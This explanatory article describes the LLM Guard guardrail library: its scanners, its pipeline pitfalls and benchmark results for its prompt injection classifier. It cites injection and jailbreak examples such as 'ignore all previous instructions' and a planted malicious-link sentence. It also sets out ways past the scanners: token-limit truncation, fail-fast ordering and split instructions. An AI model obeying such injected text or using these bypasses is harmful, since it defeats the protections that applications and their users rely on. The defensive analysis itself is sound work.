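# LLM Guard: open-source input and output scanners for LLM applications

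## What LLM Guard is and how a request passes through it

LLM Guard is an open-source Python library that checks text on its way into and out of a large language model (LLM), the type of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The startup Laiyer AI released it in 2023. Developers choose which of the library's scanners to use in their application. Each scanner checks text for one kind of problem, such as personal data, leaked passwords or toxic language, and some also rewrite the text. A May 2025 README, reproduced by the open-source software catalogue Ecosyste.ms, lists 15 scanners for prompts and 21 for model outputs. Because the library handles only text and doesn't access a model's internals, it works with any provider's models.

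LLM Guard is a guardrail: software outside a language model that checks, changes or blocks the model's inputs or outputs.

### Why an application checks the text around a model

One reason is privacy. Whatever a user pastes into a chat box goes to the company that runs the model. *Anonymize Scanner*, a page in Protect AI's documentation for the library, warns that some providers may train their models on this data.

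Another is prompt injection, text that tries to make a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of the application's. The developer's instructions and the text to be processed reach the model as one stream of words, and models do not reliably keep them apart. In a direct injection, the user types the attack. Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, gives the stock example of a user telling the model to ignore all previous instructions. In an indirect injection, the attack arrives in a document, web page or tool result. Langfuse's *Example*, a tutorial from a company that makes monitoring tools for LLM applications, adds a sentence to a news story about the Miami Grand Prix asking the model to end every answer with a link to a malicious site. A user who simply asks who won the race then gets the link too.

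A jailbreak is a prompt meant to make a model break its own safety rules rather than the application's instructions. In a well-known example, the user asks the model to play a dead grandmother who used to recite the recipe for napalm at bedtime. Jailbreaks and prompt injections overlap in practice. LLM Guard had a separate jailbreak scanner for its first few weeks, but Protect AI removed it in September 2023 because it did the same work as the prompt injection scanner, according to the project's *Changelog*.

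Many scanners compute a score for a text and flag the text if the score exceeds a threshold. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless text. Suppose a detector receives 1,000 prompts, 50 of them attacks, and flags 40 of the attacks and 19 harmless prompts. Its recall, the share of attacks that it flags, is 80%. Its false-positive rate, the share of harmless texts that it flags, is 2% (19 of 950). Its precision, the share of flagged texts that are attacks, is 68% (40 of 59). Precision depends heavily on how common attacks are. If only 5 of the 1,000 prompts are attacks, the same detector flags 4 attacks and about 20 harmless prompts, and its precision drops to 17%.

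Protect AI's threshold for the prompt injection scanner varies across its own materials. Its *Prompt Injection Scanner* page uses 0.5, its online demo starts at 0.75, and its *Langchain* page, which shows how to use the library with a popular framework for LLM applications, uses 0.95.

### From startup to archive

The GitHub repository dates from 27 July 2023, when it belonged to Laiyer AI, and the first release followed on 7 August. On 31 January 2024 Protect AI (2024), a Seattle company that sells security software for machine learning, announced that it had bought Laiyer AI and would offer a commercial version of LLM Guard alongside the free one. The library had about 13,000 downloads. The announcement's subheading credits the tool with over 2.5 million downloads a month, but the body of the announcement shows that this figure is for the project's models on Hugging Face, a site where people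 publish AI models and code.

New versions came out every few weeks until August 2024. The next, version 0.3.16, came out nine months later, on 19 May 2025, and was the last. *Extends AI security leadership with comprehensive protection for the entire AI lifecycle* (2025), a Palo Alto Networks statement of 22 July, confirms that the company had completed its purchase of Protect AI. It describes plans to build Protect AI's technology into a commercial platform, Prisma AIRS, and does not mention LLM Guard.

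The GitHub repository is now archived, meaning it is read-only. *LLM Guard Is Archived*, a post by Ben for a company that sells a competing product, dates this to 9 July 2026. Cankurt's review *LLM Guard*, updated in October 2026, reports a notice from Protect AI that it no longer maintains the project or its Hugging Face models. The package still installs, and a community fork continues the code independently. The fork's PyPI page, *LLM Guard Rails*, lists fixes for a critical vulnerability in one of LLM Guard's dependencies and for a bug that made one scanner ignore its language setting.

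### Scan, call the model, scan again

The developer passes a list of input scanners and the user's prompt to the function `scan_prompt`, which runs the scanners in order. Each scanner returns the text (possibly rewritten), a true-or-false verdict on whether the text is valid, and a risk score. After the last scanner finishes, `scan_prompt` returns the final text and every scanner's verdict and score.

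Next the application sends that text to its model, without involving LLM Guard. It then passes the answer to `scan_output` with a list of output scanners, which return the same three things. Output scanners also receive the prompt because some compare it with the answer, for instance to check that the answer is relevant or in the same language.

The changelog defines the risk score as running from 0 for no risk to 1 for high risk. The score is not a probability, and its calculation involves more than the classifier's raw output. In one run of the Langfuse tutorial, a scanner for banned topics gave "war crimes" a 0.93 match with violence and returned a risk score of 1.0. Version 0.3.16 then changed the calculation again, so an application with its own cut-offs may behave differently after the upgrade.

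Each scanner receives the text as the previous one left it, so the order of the scanners matters. In the demo that Protect AI hosts on Hugging Face, for example, the code overwrites the prompt with each scanner's result before running the next scanner. If the scanner that removes personal data runs first, all the later ones check a text with placeholders in it. Order also matters for outputs. Cankurt's sample code restores the user's personal data in the answer and then runs Sensitive, a scanner that looks for personal data in answers. Sensitive will flag the restored data and, if the developer has switched on its redaction option, remove it again.

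The fail-fast option, added in September 2023, stops the chain at the first scanner that returns an invalid verdict. Protect AI's *Best Practices* page recommends it because it saves time, as some scanners run a neural network. The same page suggests running slow scanners on only a sample of requests when the system is busy. Sampling is reasonable for monitoring, but a scanner cannot block requests it does not check.

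Fail-fast can cause prompts to skip later scanners when an earlier scanner rewrites text. Anonymize, which replaces personal data with placeholders, marks a prompt as invalid whenever it finds something to replace, even though the text it returns is now safe to send. Protect AI's LangChain example handles this with a list of scanners whose invalid verdicts the application should disregard. Most of the published examples put Anonymize first. If an application does the same and combines that list with fail-fast, a prompt that contains an email address fails at Anonymize and the chain stops. The application then disregards the failure and sends the prompt to the model without running the prompt injection scanner, so an attacker could bypass that scanner just by including an email address. Putting the rewriting scanners last avoids the problem.

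### The application decides

`scan_prompt` and `scan_output` return verdicts but don't block anything. The application's own code has to refuse the request, send the rewritten text, ask the user to rephrase, or just log the result. One example in Langfuse's tutorial, a story generator for children, doesn't use the verdict. It tells the user to pick another topic if the risk score is above its own cut-off of 0.4.

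This leaves room for mistakes, and the published examples contain several. Cankurt's sample code raises an error if any scanner returns an invalid verdict. Its sample prompt contains a name and a card number, so Anonymize would mark it invalid and the application would reject a prompt it was supposed to clean up. Protect AI's LangChain example ignores too many verdicts. According to a code comment, the scanners on its ignore list redact text, but the list includes the prompt injection scanner, which only classifies it. An application that copies this configuration will detect injections and still send them to the model.

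A guardrail also checks only the text that the application passes to it. In the Grand Prix example, the tutorial's code passes only the user's question to LLM Guard, while the malicious sentence is in the news story. Langfuse reports that LLM Guard failed to catch the sentence, with a score of 0.0, but this score doesn't measure whether the scanner would have recognized the attack. To guard against indirect injection, a developer has to scan retrieved documents as well as the user's input.

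Protect AI's *API Client* page shows one program that waits for the scan before calling the model and another that starts both at once to save time. In the parallel version, the application can still withhold the model's answer if the prompt fails the scan. But the provider has already received the original prompt, so this arrangement does not protect personal data.

### The API server

Programs in other languages can use LLM Guard through a server that runs the library and accepts requests over HTTP. Protect AI's *API Deployment* page explains how to start the server from source or as a Docker container, and recommends at least 16 GB of memory. A configuration file lists the scanners, and the server runs them in the order listed.

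A program sends a prompt to `/analyze/prompt` and a model's answer to `/analyze/output`. Each returns the rewritten text, an overall verdict and a score for each scanner. The overall verdict is valid only if every scanner returned valid, so a prompt that the server has cleaned gets the same verdict as one that contains an attack. The documentation of Flowable, a business automation product, includes a script meant to separate the two cases. When the verdict is invalid, the script lets the sanitized version through if the server has sanitized the text, and otherwise blocks the request. A prompt with both a phone number and an injection would apparently pass, because the server would have sanitized the phone number.

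According to Protect AI's *API* page, fail-fast is off by default on the server, but Protect AI recommends turning it on. By default, the server times out after 10 seconds when scanning a prompt and after 30 when scanning an output, and returns an error. The application must then either block the unscanned text or let it through. Since version 0.3.12, the server has used lighter models than the library, which makes it faster but slightly less accurate.

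### A name and a card number

Suppose a customer types the name John Doe and the card number 4242-4242-4242-4242, and asks for a letter telling the bank to cancel the card. The application has already created a Vault, which stores the personal data that each placeholder stands for, and has given it to both Anonymize and the matching output scanner, Deanonymize.

Anonymize finds the name and the number using text patterns and a language model trained to spot names. It replaces the name with `[REDACTED_PERSON_1]` and the number with a similar placeholder, and records both placeholders and their original values in the Vault. The application ignores Anonymize's invalid verdict, for the reason above, and sends the rewritten prompt to the model. The model writes a letter that refers to the card by its placeholder and signs it `[REDACTED_PERSON_1]`. Deanonymize then looks up each placeholder in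 the Vault, as Protect AI's *Deanonymize Scanner* page describes, and puts the original value back. The customer gets an ordinary letter, and the model's provider never receives the name or the number.

The method works when the model only has to copy the data, but it fails when the task depends on the data's actual value. For example, a model that receives only a placeholder cannot check whether the customer mistyped a digit.

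Deanonymize can restore the original values only if the Vault still exists when the answer comes back. As Ben points out, the Vault lives inside one running process, and the developer has to manage it. If the process restarts between the two scans, Deanonymize finds no match and the customer receives a letter signed `[REDACTED_PERSON_1]`. The same happens if two copies of the application share the work and the answer goes to the copy that did not handle the prompt. Cankurt advises busy sites to run several server processes behind a load balancer, which can cause this problem unless something routes both requests to the same process. Protect AI removed caching from the server in June 2024 because the cache caused similar problems with multiple workers.

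Anonymize can also insert made-up names and numbers instead of placeholders. Losing the Vault is then worse, because the letter goes out with a plausible false name and nothing in the text reveals the error.

Sharing a Vault between users is a more serious error, because it can disclose one user's data to another. Deanonymize replaces any placeholder listed in the Vault with the original text, whoever that text came from. One user could type `[REDACTED_PERSON_1]`, ask the model to repeat it, and receive a name from another user's data. A copy of the server's code on Hugging Face, from before caching was removed, has this vulnerability. It creates one Vault at startup, uses it for every request, and passes the scanners nothing that identifies the user. A developer who calls the library directly can avoid the problem by creating a new Vault for each conversation and discarding it afterwards.

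## The scanners and the models behind them

LLM Guard's scanners detect problems in four main ways. Some apply fixed rules, some look for names and other personal details, some run a small neural network that sorts texts into categories, and some compare one text with another. Laiyer AI and Protect AI trained a few of the neural networks, including the one that detects prompt injections, and took most of the others from Hugging Face. A handful of scanners work differently. ReadingTime, for example, checks that a user could read the answer within a set time.

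### Fixed rules

BanSubstrings looks for words or phrases that the developer has banned. According to Protect AI's *Ban Substrings Scanner* page, the scanner can search at string level, which finds a banned phrase anywhere in the prompt, even inside a longer word, or at word level, which finds only whole words. A single match makes the prompt invalid.

The page's example, a list of competitors for a financial company, shows how easily such rules go wrong. It matches at string level and ignores case, so the banned name "Citi" also matches "cities". The list also lacks a comma between "Chase" and "M1 Finance", so Python joins them into "ChaseM1 Finance" and the scanner misses both names. Adding the comma would make the scanner flag "purchase", which contains "chase".

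Regex works the same way but matches patterns instead of fixed phrases. Protect AI's demo has a pattern for the word "Bearer" followed by a string of characters, which is how many programs send access tokens. Until version 0.3.16, both scanners redacted only the first match, according to Protect AI's changelog. If a prompt contained a banned phrase twice, the second copy still reached the model.

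The Secrets scanner looks for passwords and access keys using detect-secrets, a library from the review site Yelp. Protect AI's *Secrets Scanner* page lists the known formats it covers, such as keys for AWS, GitHub and Slack, along with "high entropy" strings, whose characters look random. The entropy check can catch a key in an unfamiliar format, but it can also flag harmless random strings, such as the identifiers that version-control software gives each version of a file. It is little help with a password like "Summer2024", which looks like ordinary text.

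InvisibleText removes Unicode characters that don't appear on screen but that a language model can still read. Protect AI's *Invisible Text Scanner* page warns that users can paste such characters into a chat when they copy text from a website. When Protect AI tried the attack on OpenAI's API, it worked with a prompt containing only invisible characters, but the model ignored those characters if the prompt also contained ordinary text.

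TokenLimit rejects very long prompts, which attackers can use to slow a service down or run up its bill. It uses OpenAI's tiktoken library to count tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Protect AI's *Token Limit Scanner* page gives a rule of thumb that 100 tokens are about 75 English words. However, *A warning about tiktoken, BPE, and OpenAI models* (Willison, 2024) reports the developer Tom MacWright's finding that tiktoken's running time grows faster than the length of the text, so a string of 100,000 characters could tie up a server. An attacker could therefore use TokenLimit itself to overload a service unless the application limits the number of characters first.

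### Names and other entities

Anonymize uses named-entity recognition to find people's names, which a pattern can't describe the way it can an email address. A model labels each word as part of the name of a person, place or organization, or as none of these. The scanner builds on Presidio, an open-source library from Microsoft, and Protect AI recommends the model dslim/bert-base-NER.

Each detection has a confidence score, but Anonymize's default threshold is 0, so it accepts even very uncertain detections. This is a sensible default for privacy, though Anonymize also replaces some words that aren't personal data.

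Anonymize's gaps are mostly in the types of data it looks for. In the demo code on Hugging Face, locations, dates, US passport numbers and medical license numbers are optional additions to the default list, so the scanner apparently leaves them in the prompt unless the developer adds them. It recognizes Bitcoin wallets but no other cryptocurrency wallets. One line of the documentation lists English and Chinese as supported languages, but another describes detection as English-specific. The second line is probably out of date, since Protect AI added Chinese in February 2024.

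Sensitive applies the same kind of recognition to the model's answers. BanCompetitors uses it to find organizations in a text, then checks them against the developer's list. This avoids the problem with "Citi", because a recognition model is unlikely to label "cities" as an organization. But Protect AI's *Ban Competitors Scanner* page cautions that the list must include every common abbreviation and subsidiary, and that the scanner may miss the context in which a name appears. For example, the scanner would flag a customer's question about how to move an account from a competitor, even though the customer has a good reason to name the competitor.

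### Small text classifiers

A text classifier is a model that assigns a text to one of a few categories and gives a confidence for its choice. The Toxicity scanner, for example, uses the classifier unitary/unbiased-toxic-roberta, from the company Unitary. If the model classifies a text as toxic, the score is its confidence, according to Protect AI's *Toxicity Scanner* page. If not, the score is 1 minus the confidence, so a text that the model rates harmless with 90% confidence scores 0.1. By default, the scanner flags scores above 0.5.

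The Hugging Face page for the model, Unitary's *unbiased-toxic-roberta*, warns that this copy gives different results from Unitary's own Detoxify library and recommends the library's models instead. Test results for Detoxify may therefore not apply to LLM Guard.

MaliciousURLs finds web addresses in an answer and scores each one with a version of CodeBERT, a model for computer code. Protect AI's *Malicious URLs Scanner* page sets the threshold at 0.7. Because the model scores only the address, a phishing page at an ordinary-looking address can pass. The Bias scanner uses valurank/distilroberta-bias and works only in English, according to Protect AI's *Bias Detection Scanner* page.

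NoRefusal flags answers in which the model declines a request. A refusal is harmless in itself, but it can show that someone is trying to get harmful output. The scanner uses distilroberta-base-rejection-v1, a classifier that Protect AI trained. Protect AI's *No Refusal Scanner* page also describes a light version that only looks for common refusal phrases. This version is faster but misses refusals that are worded unusually.

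To reduce false alarms from the Gibberish scanner, Protect AI raised the scanner's threshold in May 2024 and let developers ignore the category "mild gibberish", which it had been flagging too often. The Language scanner uses papluca/xlm-roberta-base-language-detection to check that a text is in a permitted language. The demo offers 20 languages, but not Korean or Indonesian.

### Comparing one text with another

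Relevance checks whether an answer is on the same subject as the prompt. A model called BAAI/bge-base-en-v1.5 converts each text into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the scanner calculates the cosine similarity between the two lists:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The closer the result is to 1, the more alike the texts are. In the example on Protect AI's *Relevance Scanner* page, a question about mitochondria and an answer about the Eiffel Tower score below the 0.5 threshold. A wrong answer about mitochondria would probably pass, because it shares the question's subject. A correct one-word answer might fail because it gives the embedding model so little text.

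FactualConsistency uses natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither. It applies the model MoritzLaurer/deberta-v3-base-zeroshot-v1.1-all-33 to the prompt and the answer, and the example on Protect AI's *Factual Consistency Scanner* page sets the minimum score at 0.7. The scanner compares the answer only with the prompt and doesn't check facts against any outside source. If a user asks why Sydney is the capital of Australia and the LLM replies that the capital is Canberra, the scanner may flag this correct answer because it contradicts the prompt, while an answer that accepted the false premise would agree with it.

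BanTopics uses the same kind of model to test whether a prompt is about a banned topic. The developer supplies the topics as ordinary words, such as "violence", and the model scores how well each one fits the text. This method, zero-shot classification, needs no training examples for a new topic, but the result depends on how the topic is worded. Protect AI's *Ban Topics Scanner* page recommends experimenting with longer descriptions.

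### How the prompt injection classifier works

PromptInjection is also a text classifier. Laiyer AI first used models that other developers had trained, then switched in November 2023 to its own, deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection (ProtectAI v1). In April 2024, Protect AI replaced it with deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2 (ProtectAI v2), which is still the default in the library's last release.

Both are fine-tuned versions of DeBERTa-v3-base, a language model from Microsoft. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on examples of one task, in this case texts labeled "injection" or "no injection". Protect AI's *Model Card for deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection* (2023) gives v1's size as 184 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. A model this small can run on an ordinary processor.

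DeBERTa does not write replies as a chatbot does. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these through 12 layers, each of which adjusts every token's numbers according to the tokens around it. The word "ignore" can thus count differently in "ignore your instructions" and "ignore the typo". A final layer produces two numbers, z₀ for harmless text and z₁ for an injection, and a standard formula called softmax converts them into a probability:

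p(injection) = e^z₁ / (e^z₀ + e^z₁)

If z₀ is 0 and z₁ is 2, the probability is about 0.88. The scanner would flag this text at a threshold of 0.5 or 0.75, but not at 0.95, the threshold in Protect AI's LangChain example.

Since November 2023, the scanner's risk score has depended on its threshold as well as on this probability, so changing the threshold can change a text's score. The changelog doesn't give the formula. A developer who wants a stricter or looser check is therefore better off adjusting the threshold and using the scanner's verdict than comparing the risk score with a separate cut-off.

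### Long prompts and match types

The sample code for both versions truncates text to 512 tokens, or about 380 English words. LLM Guard has also truncated long prompts to the model's maximum length since version 0.3.1. If the scanner classifies a long text in one piece, an attacker can get past it by putting the injection after the cutoff.

This matters most for indirect injection. Protect AI says injections are especially potent in chatbots that retrieve documents from a database, chatbots that browse the web, and customer service programs that read emails. All three often handle texts longer than 380 words. When it announced v2, Protect AI said it was planning models that could handle long retrieved documents, but only for its commercial customers.

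The match type setting, which determines how the scanner divides the text, offers a partial remedy. With the full-text option, used in the documentation's example, the classifier processes the whole prompt at once, up to the limit. It can use context across sentences, but a single malicious sentence may have little effect on the score of a long, otherwise harmless prompt.

With the sentence setting, the classifier scores each sentence separately, so an injection in the last sentence of a long document gets its own score. Protect AI's changelog describes this setting as more accurate but slower. But an attacker can spread an instruction over several sentences that each look harmless, and a legitimate sentence such as "Ignore the previous paragraph" loses the context that would explain it.

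More sentences also mean more chances of a false alarm. Suppose the classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless sentences, its errors are independent, and one flagged sentence is enough to reject the whole prompt. A harmless document of 30 sentences then has a 26% chance of rejection (1 − 0.99³⁰).

Version 0.3.12 added further match types, including one that splits the text into chunks of many sentences. This preserves more context and leaves fewer pieces to score. In the same example, if the 30 sentences fit into two chunks, the chance of a false alarm drops to 2%. An injection can still be split between two chunks. F5's *Prompt Guard* page, which covers tools built around a similar classifier, describes overlapping chunks, which make a short attack at a boundary more likely to appear whole in one of them. The library documented in DragonHPC's *dragon.ai.inference.prompt_guard_utils.PromptGuard*,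 also built around Prompt Guard, uses the highest score of any chunk as the score for the whole text.

### Training data and stated limits

Laiyer AI trained v1 on a mixture of about 30% injections and 70% harmless prompts. The *Model Card for deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection* names 12 public datasets. One comes from Gandalf, a game by the security company Lakera in which players try to trick a model into revealing a password, and another from HackAPrompt, a prompt injection competition. The harmless prompts include ordinary requests to chatbots. The training log shows three passes through the data, each with 36,130 steps of eight texts, or about 289,000 texts per pass. According to the card, the model may do badly on styles or topics missing from this data.

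For v2, Protect AI built a new dataset of more than 300,000 prompts. It drew on 22 public datasets and on attacks that the company wrote using research papers, security competitions and user feedback, according to its *Model Card for deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2*. The company tried over 20 configurations, varying the data and the training settings. It also generated synthetic examples aimed at v1's errors, according to its announcement of the model, *NEW to LLM Guard*. One of the 22 datasets is a copy of XSTest, which includes harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process. Such examples can teach a classifier not to flag a prompt because of a single word.

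The biggest change in v2 was the removal of most jailbreaks from the training data. V1 had been trained partly on ChatGPT jailbreak prompts, and some users wanted v2 to detect jailbreaks better. Protect AI decided not to pursue this, citing the software developer Simon Willison's distinction between jailbreaks and prompt injections. The company argued that jailbreaks needed a separate classifier and told readers to "stay tuned", but the changelog lists no jailbreak scanner in any later release.

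The model card states that v2 does not detect jailbreaks. A developer could easily miss this, because the scanner's documentation page has only one link to example attacks, and it leads to a website of jailbreak prompts. In a video walkthrough accompanying Langfuse's *LLM Security & Guardrails*, the scanner misses a role-play jailbreak that a competing product blocks.

V2 also handles only English, although many chatbots will follow instructions in other languages. A developer can reduce this risk by rejecting non-English prompts with the Language scanner, but that doesn't suit an application with international users.

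The card's last warning is against scanning system prompts (the developer's instructions to the model), because v2 produces false positives on them. Like many injections, a system prompt consists of commands about how the model should behave, so these errors are unsurprising. An application should therefore scan the user's text before combining it with the system prompt. F5's tool skips system messages by default.

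Protect AI saw frequent retraining as an advantage of small classifiers, which are cheap enough to update "potentially weekly" as new attacks appear. But LLM Guard's default model, v2, has stayed the same since April 2024. Protect AI no longer maintains it, so someone else would have to retrain it on newer attacks.

### Speed

Protect AI timed the prompt injection scanner on a text of length 384, but didn't specify whether this means characters or tokens. A scan took 213 milliseconds on average on an AWS m5.xlarge, a rented server without a graphics processor (GPU). Using the ONNX runtime, software that runs trained models more efficiently, cut this to 104 milliseconds on the same server and 7.7 milliseconds on a server with a GPU.

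The results also have a misleading column headed "QPS", which normally stands for queries per second. The first server's value of 1,804 is 384 divided by the latency in seconds, so it counts units of text, not requests. At 213 milliseconds per request, the server completes about 4.7 requests a second if it runs them one after another.

LLM Guard runs its scanners in sequence, so their latencies add up. The table shows Protect AI's average latencies for four input scanners that an application might combine.

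| Scanner | Text length | m5.xlarge (ms) | m5.xlarge with ONNX (ms) | GPU with ONNX (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymize | 317 | 177 | 129 | 38 |
| PromptInjection | 384 | 213 | 104 | 8 |
| Toxicity | 97 | 86 | 34 | 5 |
| BanTopics | 100 | 416 | 124 | 22 |
| Total | | 893 | 391 | 73 |

On the first server, the user waits almost a second before the application calls the model. The delay for a prompt of length 384 would probably be longer, since Protect AI timed Toxicity and BanTopics on much shorter texts. BanCompetitors would add 562 milliseconds. Checking the answer with Bias, NoRefusal, FactualConsistency, Relevance and MaliciousURLs takes another 559 milliseconds, or 67 with a GPU and ONNX.

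These figures are only a rough guide because each is an average of five runs. Toxicity took 621 milliseconds on an AWS server with an AMD processor, seven times as long as on the m5.xlarge, but Bias ran faster on the AMD server. A GPU doesn't guarantee faster scans. Without ONNX, Toxicity averaged 94 milliseconds on the GPU server, slightly more than on the m5.xlarge. One slow run, perhaps the first, probably raised that average, since the slowest took around 400 milliseconds.

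## What tests of the prompt-injection detector found

Protect AI reported that its detector, ProtectAI v2, catches nearly every prompt injection. Researchers who later tested it on other texts found that it missed many more attacks and flagged from 1% to over 80% of harmless prompts. Much of this variation comes from what each group counted as an attack and how closely its harmless prompts resembled attacks.

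### Protect AI's own test

Protect AI tested v2 on about 20,000 prompts from three datasets kept out of training. According to Protect AI's model card, v2 classified 95.25% of them correctly, with 99.74% recall and 91.59% precision. V1 did almost as well on the same prompts, with 94.8% accuracy, 99.6% recall and 90.9% precision. V2's accuracy was 99.93% on the evaluation data Protect AI used during training, so its error rate was nearly 70 times as high on the three other datasets.

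The card doesn't give a false-positive rate, but the other figures determine it. Let p be the share of prompts that were attacks. V2 missed 0.26% of these, or 0.0026p. A precision of 91.59% means that 8.41% of its flags were wrong, so false alarms came to 0.9974p × 0.0841 / 0.9159, or about 0.0916p. Together these errors made up 4.75% of all prompts:

0.0026p + 0.0916p = 0.0475

This gives p ≈ 0.50, so about half the prompts were attacks. The detector therefore wrongly flagged about 4.6% of all prompts, or 9.3% of the harmless ones.

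Attacks are much rarer in most real applications. Suppose 10 of an application's 10,000 requests are attacks. V2 would probably catch all 10, but it would also flag about 930 (9%) of the 9,990 harmless requests. If the application blocked every flagged request, it would turn away those legitimate requests too. If a person checked the flags instead, they would read about 94 prompts for each real attack.

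The 9% figure depends on the harmless prompts in Protect AI's three datasets, which the card doesn't name. Other researchers' results suggest the rate is lower for everyday requests and much higher for some specialized ones.

### Harmless prompts with suspicious words

Lakera (2024), which sells a competing detector called Lakera Guard, published an early outside comparison using its Prompt Injection Test (PINT), a private collection of 3,007 English texts. In June 2024, v2 scored 91.57%, v1 scored 88.66% and Lakera Guard scored 98.10%. Lakera says it never trains its product on these texts. V2 had the highest score of any freely downloadable model listed. PINT mixes injections, jailbreaks, chats, documents and harmless look-alikes, and its single score doesn't separate missed attacks from false alarms.

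In *InjecGuard* (October 2024), Li and Liu measured the two kinds of error separately. They were interested in over-defense, the tendency to flag harmless text because it contains words common in attacks, such as "ignore". They compared word frequencies in attacks and ordinary prompts, picked 113 trigger words, and had GPT-4o-mini write harmless sentences containing one, two or three of them. After manual checks, the resulting dataset, NotInject, had 339 sentences.

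V2 correctly classified only 56.64% of the sentences in NotInject, which are harmless but contain trigger words, and flagged the other 147 as injections. In one example from the paper, a programmer asks whether they can ignore a warning in their code. V2 classified this question as an injection, and its internal weights were concentrated on the word "ignore". The test is slightly unfair to v2 because NotInject includes some Chinese and Russian, and v2 handles only English. On harmless prompts without deliberate trigger words, v2 was right 86.20% of the time. It caught 48.60% of attacks from PINT and a benchmark of indirect injections.

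A classifier of this size can be less over-defensive than v2. Li and Liu trained their own classifier, also based on DeBERTa-v3-base, on extra harmless examples built around the words that had misled an earlier version. It flagged about 13% of the NotInject sentences, compared with 43% for v2.

*CAPTURE* (Kholkar and Ahuja, 2025) tested similar trigger words inside requests to six kinds of assistant. The share of harmless requests that V2 flagged ranged from 27% for a Python assistant to 82% for a travel assistant. V2 also missed 15% to 31% of the attacks. For the travel assistant, it flagged 85% of attacks, barely more than the 82% of harmless requests, so a flag was almost no help in telling the two apart.

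These figures should be treated with some caution because Kholkar and Ahuja may have reversed the labels of another model in the same study, Li and Liu's classifier. They report that it was wrong on at least 98% of attacks and at least 98% of harmless prompts in five of the six settings. Swapping its two labels would make it nearly perfect in those settings. V2's results don't show this pattern.

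### Jailbreaks and harmful requests

*Adversarial Prompt Evaluation*, a 2025 study at IBM Research by Zizzo, Cornacchia and colleagues, compared 15 defenses on about 22,000 prompts, 2,220 of them malicious. V2 caught 27% of the malicious prompts, its lowest recall on a large benchmark, and its precision was 74%.

On the first 11,387 prompts, v2's AUC (area under the curve) was 0.57. AUC is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen harmless text. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and random scoring gives 0.5. V2 therefore did only a little better than chance on these prompts, and changing the threshold could not have fixed that.

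However, most of the malicious prompts were jailbreaks or plain harmful requests, which v2 was not built to catch. Among the named datasets, only a collection from the Gandalf game and a small set of attempts to extract system prompts clearly consist of injections. The 27% figure can help a developer judge whether v2 will stop misuse in general, but it is a poor measure of how well v2 detects injections.

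The harmless prompts in the same study were mostly everyday questions, instructions and chats. The recall and precision of v2 imply that it flagged about 213 of these 19,870 prompts, or 1.1%. At that rate, the application with 10,000 requests would get about 107 false alarms instead of 930, which is still more than 10 for each real attack.

### Ordinary injections and look-alikes

In *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (May 2026), Akinrele and Gowda ran LLM Guard's PromptInjection scanner itself, with v2 as its classifier. On four test sets, they compared it with detectors they had trained.

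One of their measures is macro-F1. The F1 score combines precision (P) and recall (R) into one number:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Macro-F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for detecting attacks and one for recognizing harmless prompts. A detector therefore can't get a high score by flagging every prompt. On a set with equal numbers of attacks and harmless prompts, guessing by coin flip would score about 0.5.

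Akinrele and Gowda tested the scanner on 3,986 prompts from a standard injection benchmark, where its macro-F1 was 0.72, almost the same as the best of their own detectors (0.73). The score fell to 0.45 on a different set of injections combined with NotInject's harmless sentences. They had chosen the thresholds on a separate set of 149 prompts that mixed injections with harmful requests, so the library's default threshold might give different scores.

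The other main measure doesn't depend on that choice. It is the share of attacks a detector catches when its threshold is set to flag 5% of the harmless prompts in the test.

| Attacks | Harmless prompts | Caught by LLM Guard | Caught by the study's best detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests and injections, from the same sources as the study's training data | From the same sources | 27% | 96% |
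| Harmful requests | Ordinary instructions | 21% | 59% |
| Injections | NotInject sentences | 0.3% | 60% |
| Injections | Standard benchmark | 33% | 32% |

Many of the "attacks" in the first two rows are harmful requests, which is also a problem with the IBM benchmark. The study's detectors also had an advantage in the first row because they had trained on similar data.

The last two rows are fairer to LLM Guard. On the standard benchmark, it caught more attacks than any of the study's own detectors but missed two thirds of them. With 10 attacks among 10,000 similar requests, it would catch about three and raise 500 false alarms. With NotInject, the 0.3% is one attack out of 339. At least 5% of the harmless sentences scored as high as nearly all the attacks, so a threshold that let those sentences through also let through nearly all the attacks. The study's simplest detector, which uses only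 the frequencies of words and word pairs, had a macro-F1 of 0.81 on this set.

All these tests use fixed collections of attacks, and an attacker who adapts to the detector would probably get more past it.

### Questions about security and changes of format

*PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026), published in September, reports better results for v2 at catching injections. Its main set has 3,918 prompts, about half of them attacks. At a threshold of 0.5, v2 caught 86% of the attacks and had an F1 score of 0.904, which together imply that it flagged about 5% of the harmless prompts. Its AUC was 0.974, compared with 0.57 on the first part of the IBM benchmark.

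False alarms were far more common in two test sets designed to provoke them. The first contains 1,472 harmless prompts about topics such as software vulnerabilities, system prompts and prompt injection itself. Shire and Kim took 872 of these from public collections and wrote the other 600. V2 flagged 21.6% of the prompts. This result is relevant to a company whose users work in security, but it doesn't predict the false-alarm rate for a shop's customer service bot.

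For the second set, Shire and Kim took 333 of the harmless prompts and made three versions of each. One put the prompt inside JSON, a common data format, another surrounded it with unrelated text, and the third added an opening that resembled a system prompt. V2 flagged 45% of these altered prompts. Protect AI acknowledges V2's weakness on system prompts, but the JSON version resembles text that an AI agent would routinely receive from its tools.

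V2 did better on both sets than the three detectors that Shire and Kim trained, which flagged 38% to 47% of the security prompts and 78% to 81% of the reformatted ones. Meta's Prompt Guard 2 classifier flagged only 15% of the security prompts, but it caught only 37% of the attacks in the main set.

Changing the threshold didn't solve the problem. Shire and Kim found that a threshold of 0.002 gave v2 its best F1 score on a separate part of their data. At this setting, v2 caught 91% of the attacks instead of 86%, but it flagged 32% of the security prompts and 66% of the reformatted ones. The other 9% of attacks scored below 0.002, far from borderline, so a developer can't catch them by making the scanner slightly stricter.

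### Legal contracts

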